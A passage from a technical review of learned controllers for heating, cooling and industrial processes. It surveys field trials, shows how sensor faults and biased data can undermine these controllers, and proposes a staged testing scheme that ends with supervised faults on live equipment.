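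| Faults in the training data | Humidity, degraded sensor | Humidity, dirty sensor | Temperature, aged sensor | Carbon dioxide, overheated sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift only | 61 | 44 | 62 | 63 |
| Bias only | 70 | 79 | 39 | 81 |
| Gain only | 79 | 78 | 61 | 88 |
| Noise, gain and bias together | 84 | 83 | 66 | 89 |
| Real faults | 85 | 85 | 63 | 89 |

Training on the combination did about as well as training on real faults. Training on drift alone failed on humidity, where the detector gave almost every reading the same label. But Attarha and Förster report the best result for each fault type after adjusting the fault sizes, which would not be possible in a plant without labelled faults. The pattern also did not hold for their second detector, a convolutional network. On the degraded humidity sensor, it labelled 84% of readings correctly after training on gain faults alone and 75%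 after training on the combination. The experiment supports injecting several errors into one sensor at once, at least as one of the training cases, but it used a few cheap sensors and no controller.

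## Learned controllers on real equipment and what happened when sensors failed

Instrument records show how sensors fail, but seeing how a learned controller responds requires running it on real equipment. Such trials are rare, and most of the published ones involve heating and cooling buildings. *AI-driven HVAC control optimisation for enhancing energy efficiency and indoor environmental quality* (Otoo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 143 journal papers from 2020 to 2025 and reports that only 8 of 130 studies (6%) reached a field or test-bed trial. The figure is not limited to reinforcement learning, since many of the papers use a neural network only to predict temperatures for a conventional optimiser. It also excludes conference papers and preprints, and counts test beds together with working buildings.

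Other counts also find few field tests. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) draws on 56 field tests in commercial buildings, published between 2005 and 2023, that include both reinforcement learning and model predictive control, which uses a model of the building to plan ahead at every step. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) cites reviews that found 14 published commercial trials of predictive control and three of reinforcement learning. For homes, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, found four earlier trials of reinforcement learning, totaling 43 days of testing. Cost is one reason for the shortage. Siemens stopped its work on predictive control for commercial buildings around 2016, after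 a project on five floors of an office building concluded that energy savings alone would probably not repay the initial investment.

### Two occupied houses

Mulayim and colleagues ran a learned controller in a 1920s house in Indiana from 23 January to 23 February 2025. Each night the controller updated its small physical model of the house with that day's data. Each hour it planned the next 24 hours of heating and sent a set point to the heat pump's thermostat. After correction for the weather, it used 20.9% less energy than a constant set point (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.4%). Predictive control, tested in the same house two winters earlier, saved 18.1%.

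Much of the learned controller's saving came from keeping the house colder, at an average of 18.3 degrees C against 19.9 under the constant set point. After adjustment for indoor temperature, the learned controller saved 8.0% and predictive control saved 11.3%. The occupants reported discomfort three times.

Failures of the internet link or the measurement system interrupted the controller five times, for about seven days in total. Each took half a day to two days of work to fix. The researchers excluded days with communication problems or less than 20 hours of operation, leaving 23 days of data. This makes sense for measuring energy savings, but it removes the days that would show how the controller handles bad data. The main protection was a minimum set point of 17 degrees, and the thermostat could run the heat pump without the learned controller.

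Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, tested a policy in an occupied house in Madrid from 24 March to 5 April 2026. The policy was trained in a simulator and did not change during the trial. Every 30 minutes it set the temperature of the heating water and the valves of the underfloor circuits. Temperatures stayed within the occupants' chosen limits, except for brief peaks less than 1 degree above them in one zone. However, no conventional controller ran for comparison, and on sunny days some rooms grew warmer with their valves closed. The occupants could also change the set points, and sometimes did so when the slow floor heating did not respond at once.

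The house lacked two of the simulator's signals, diffuse sunlight and the temperature of the water returning to the heat pump, so Manjavacas and colleagues retrained the policy without them. The indoor humidity readings also differed from the simulated ones, partly because people showered and left the bathroom door open. Because the simulator was wrong, a fault detector trained in it might have rejected a working humidity sensor. The researchers added sudden increases in moisture to the simulator.

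The faults they describe during live operation were in the connections to the valves. Metal enclosures weakened the Wi-Fi signal, and a disconnected relay could leave a valve in its old position until the next decision half an hour later. Their robustness tests varied the insulation, windows and air leaks of a simulated building, but not its sensors.

### A hotel system with a bound on corrupt readings

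In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) describe a system for hotels that they claim limits the influence of any corrupt reading. One network forecasts the temperature at each air-conditioning unit, and a separate policy proposes a position for the unit's chilled-water valve. The claimed limit applies only to the forecasting network.

Every five minutes the forecaster predicts the next temperature. When the next reading arrives, the software uses the prediction error to make one small adjustment to the network's weights. The network never stops learning, so a bad reading is also a bad training example. To guard against this, the software fills a missing reading from the same unit's recent values at that time of day, clips temperatures to a plausible range, and skips any adjustment that is not a finite number. It also limits the size of the gradient, so that a corrupt reading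 can move each weight by no more than the learning rate, however large the error.

The limit is looser than that with Adam, a common optimiser. At its usual settings, a sudden large error after a calm period can move a weight by about three times the learning rate. The limit also applies separately to each of the day's 288 five-minute cycles. Ali and colleagues argue that the next genuine reading pulls the weights back, which is true after a spike but not when a sensor stays biased. A lasting bias would teach the forecaster to predict the biased readings, and its errors would then look normal.

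They also state that a corrupt reading leaves the stored daily pattern unchanged, but this can be true only of readings that the checks reject. Their update rule gives each accepted reading half the weight in the stored value, so a 2-degree bias that passed the checks would shift the pattern by 1 degree after one day and 1.75 degrees after three.

The evidence for the forecaster comes from 18 months of hotel records, replayed through the same software that would run live. Over a three-month replay, its average error was between 0.11 and 0.39 degrees, depending on the type of unit. The records contained three spikes of 3.3 to 5.1 degrees, and the forecasts settled again within one to nine cycles. The spikes occurred naturally, but they were brief, and the forecaster was not controlling anything.

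The valve policy has never operated a valve. Since 19 September 2026, a fixed version has run in *shadow mode* on 104 units, meaning the software records its proposals while the building's existing controller operates the valves. Ali and colleagues tested a newer version, which learns every night from the building's data, on 60 days of replayed records. Neither version uses the forecasts yet, so the bound does not affect the proposed valve positions.

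Another rule limits each valve command to a change of at most 10 percentage points per cycle, so a false reading would need at least 50 minutes to move a valve from closed to fully open. A fault that lasts that long could still do so. The system also returns a unit to shadow mode if too many temperatures fall outside the comfort limits. If a biased sensor supplies those temperatures, the system may never detect the violations, just as feedback hides the bias in the tank.

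Shadow mode revealed two data problems. The energy meter was waiting for repair, so nobody could yet judge the policy's energy use. The fans in the small room units were off in 23% of cycles, but the training records had no fan status and treated the fans as always on.

### Which bias the NIST controller compensates

*Development of a Bias Compensating Q-Learning Controller for a Multi-Zone HVAC Facility* (Rizvi and Pertzborn, 2023) describes a learned controller for a laboratory facility at NIST, the US standards institute. The bias in the title is an error in what the controller learns, caused by unmeasured heat from sources such as people, lights and the weather. The method was not designed for biased sensors.

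The tank shows how this happens. With an unknown constant disturbance d, the square of the next temperature is

(0.9x + u + d)² = (0.9x + u)² + 2d(0.9x + u) + d²

A learner that describes future costs using only squares and products of x and u cannot represent the last two terms. Their effect ends up in the weights that set the controller's gain, so the learner gets the wrong gain and may diverge. Rizvi and Pertzborn add a term that absorbs the effect of the disturbance. In their experiments, the controller recovered the gains it would have learned without the disturbance.

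A constant sensor bias would act like a disturbance in the learning equation, as it did for the estimator with one thermometer. The extra term could therefore keep a 2-degree bias from distorting the learned gain, but the tank would still settle 2 degrees too cold.

### Data centres, chemical plants and water

Learned controllers have run for longer in industry. In 2018 Google let a learned system set the cooling in several of its data centres directly. A local control system checked each action against safety limits, and operators could take over at any time. In early 2022 a controller from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling, for 35 days at a chemical plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Operators had previously adjusted the column's valves by hand. The plant adopted the controller permanently in 2023, after about a year of use.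 Neither project seems to have published a test with failed sensors.

The water sector has less live evidence. In *Application of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms in Optimizing Wastewater Treatment with Time Delays* (2024), Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues trained a policy to dose the chemicals that remove phosphorus. In a simulator they had fitted to two years of data from a Danish plant, the policy cut phosphorus emissions by 36% compared with conventional control. Training it with random delays in readings and actions helped. They did not run it on the plant.

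The clearest case of a learned controller running with broken sensors is still the one at the DIII-D fusion experiment, although the engineers knew in advance which ones were out of service.

| Equipment | Time in live control | Live comparison | Sensor and data faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana house | One month, with 7 days of interruptions | Constant set point and predictive control, in an earlier winter | Natural, but the affected days were left out |
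| Madrid house | 13 days | None | Natural loss of valve connections; sensor faults not tested |
| Hotel valves | None, shadow mode only | None | Natural: broken energy meter, no fan status |
| NIST laboratory | Laboratory experiments | Ordinary Q-learning | Sensor bias not examined |
| Distillation column | 35 days, then about a year | Manual operation | No published test |
| DIII-D tokamak | Two discharges | None with an untrained policy | Natural, identified in advance |

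None of these trials included a deliberate sensor fault. Researchers did stage such faults on the walking robot Cassie, on the self-driving Lexus and in flight tests, but the controllers there were not learned policies running a process.

### Why tolerance in simulation may not carry over

One reason is that the simulated faults can be the wrong ones. Injected drift did not match field records, and most of the reported trouble in the two house trials arose in the links between instruments, computers and actuators, a kind of fault that the usual lists omit. A fault generator for such a system should include late readings and commands that never arrive, as well as bias and noise.

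Errors in the simulated plant can also undermine training for sensor faults. Ali and colleagues first trained their valve policy in a simulator that looked up the seven most similar moments in the hotel's records. In those records, valves were open when rooms were hot because the existing controller had opened them. The simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling that opening a valve causes. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use moved in the opposite direction to the valve. A policy trained there could learn the wrong response to a falsely high temperature reading, however many faults the designer injected.

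Faulty readings in the records cause a different error. A simulator fitted to data from a biased sensor treats the biased reading as the true temperature. If sensor 1 read 2 degrees high when engineers recorded the tank, a policy that performs perfectly in the resulting simulator will keep the real tank 2 degrees too cold. Adding simulated faults would not reveal the error, because the simulator's reference is wrong. The phosphorus simulator depends on the plant's instruments in the same way.

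Faults also change the training data of controllers that keep learning. Mulayim and colleagues warn that if a command is lost but logged as carried out, the controller learns a false link between action and result. They recommend reading the set point back from the thermostat before using the data. In their trial, the thermostat's own sensor also sometimes stopped the heating earlier than planned, which biased the training data. By the end, the learned model implied that sunshine cooled the house. They suggest the mismatch between planned and actual heating as a possible cause, along with too little variation in the data.

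Retraining can work well until someone repairs the sensor. If sensor 1 starts to show half the true deviation, a controller with its usual gain of 0.9 corrects too weakly, and the tank's mean squared deviation rises from 0.79 to 0.99. During retraining, heating appears to have half its former effect, so the controller doubles its gain to 1.8, which brings the deviation down to 0.89. When a technician recalibrates the sensor, that gain is twice what it should be, and the deviation rises to 4.68, worse than with no control, until the next retraining. If a test ended before the repair, the controller would appear tolerant.

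Layers of ordinary control can make a learned controller look more tolerant of bad sensor readings than it is. Boitel and Zhang designed their simulated heating policy to adjust only a thermostat's set point within a safe range, and left the existing control loop underneath. They argue that this improves safety and makes the policy easier to move between buildings.

In the tank, an ordinary controller with its own accurate thermometer could do the heating, while a learned policy that reads sensor 1 shifts the set point by at most 0.5 degrees. No fault in sensor 1 could then raise the mean squared deviation above 1.04, even if the policy had learned nothing about faults. If the ordinary controller's thermometer read 2 degrees high instead, the tank would be 1.8 degrees too cold, and the learned policy could correct at most 0.5 degrees of that. A field trial should therefore report whether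 the ordinary controller or the learned policy read the faulty sensor.

### A staged test

Ali and colleagues rank evidence in five levels: comparison in a simulator, scores on recorded data, shadow mode, a live pilot, and certified energy savings. These levels concern comfort and energy, and none includes a deliberate sensor fault, so testing fault tolerance requires another stage.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
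|---|---|---|
| Replay of records with added faults | Which readings change the proposed actions; how detectors respond to real noise | How the plant and later readings respond |
| Simulator with faults | Failures in closed loop, at no risk | Faults and plant behaviour that the simulator omits |
| Shadow mode | Missing signals, false alarms, natural faults | The effect of the policy's own actions |
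| Live pilot without staged faults | Normal performance, handover to the fallback | Tolerance of faults that do not happen to occur |
| Supervised fault on live equipment | Whether detection, control and handover work together | Rare faults and combinations that nobody staged |

Replay can greatly overstate how well an alarm detects a sensor fault. Adding 2 degrees to sensor 1 in a healthy record of the tank raises its average reading to 2 degrees, and an alarm set at three standard deviations then trips on 21% of samples. On the running tank, where feedback hides the bias, the same alarm trips on 0.3% of samples, about as often as when the sensor is healthy. Replay is suitable for checking software and detectors that compare several instruments, but a good replay score for an alarm on one reading is little evidence that the alarm will work on running equipment.

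After the simulator stage, a gate like the one from Jang and colleagues can select which policies advance, or abstain when the evidence is unclear. Its guarantees hold only for a stated set of requirements and a validated simulator. If the requirements don't include sensor faults, approval doesn't show whether a policy tolerates them.

The live pilot must run long enough to measure normal performance. Ali and colleagues estimate that measuring a 10% energy saving to within 5 percentage points takes about four weeks, and measuring a 5% saving to within 2.5 points takes about four months, both at 68% confidence. They plan to alternate controllers daily, which would not suit the Madrid house because heat stored in the floor would carry over from one controller's day to the next.

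The last stage has to create sensor faults on purpose because waiting for natural ones would take much longer. Ten thermometers that each fail once in five years on average have only about a 15% chance of at least one failure during a 30-day pilot.

In that stage, software should corrupt only the reading sent to the learned policy, while the operators and the safety system keep the original. The engineers choose in advance how far the true temperature, measured by a separate instrument, may move before the conventional controller takes over. They can first test a reading flagged as missing, then one with a small bias. An unprotected tank's temperature moves by 0.9 times the bias, so if the tank can tolerate an error of 1 degree, the first bias should be no more than about 1.1 degrees. The test should continue after the bias ends, to include the jump back to a correct reading.

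A few successful tests are weak evidence that a controller tolerates sensor faults. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 10% of such tests takes 29 independent tests without a failure. Faults simulated in software also don't reproduce the slow response and irregular growth of real fouling. Where dirt is the main problem, engineers could instead leave the policy's probe uncleaned next to a clean reference probe and let the error grow to an agreed limit. Samuelsson did this with oxygen sensors that were not controlling the plant.
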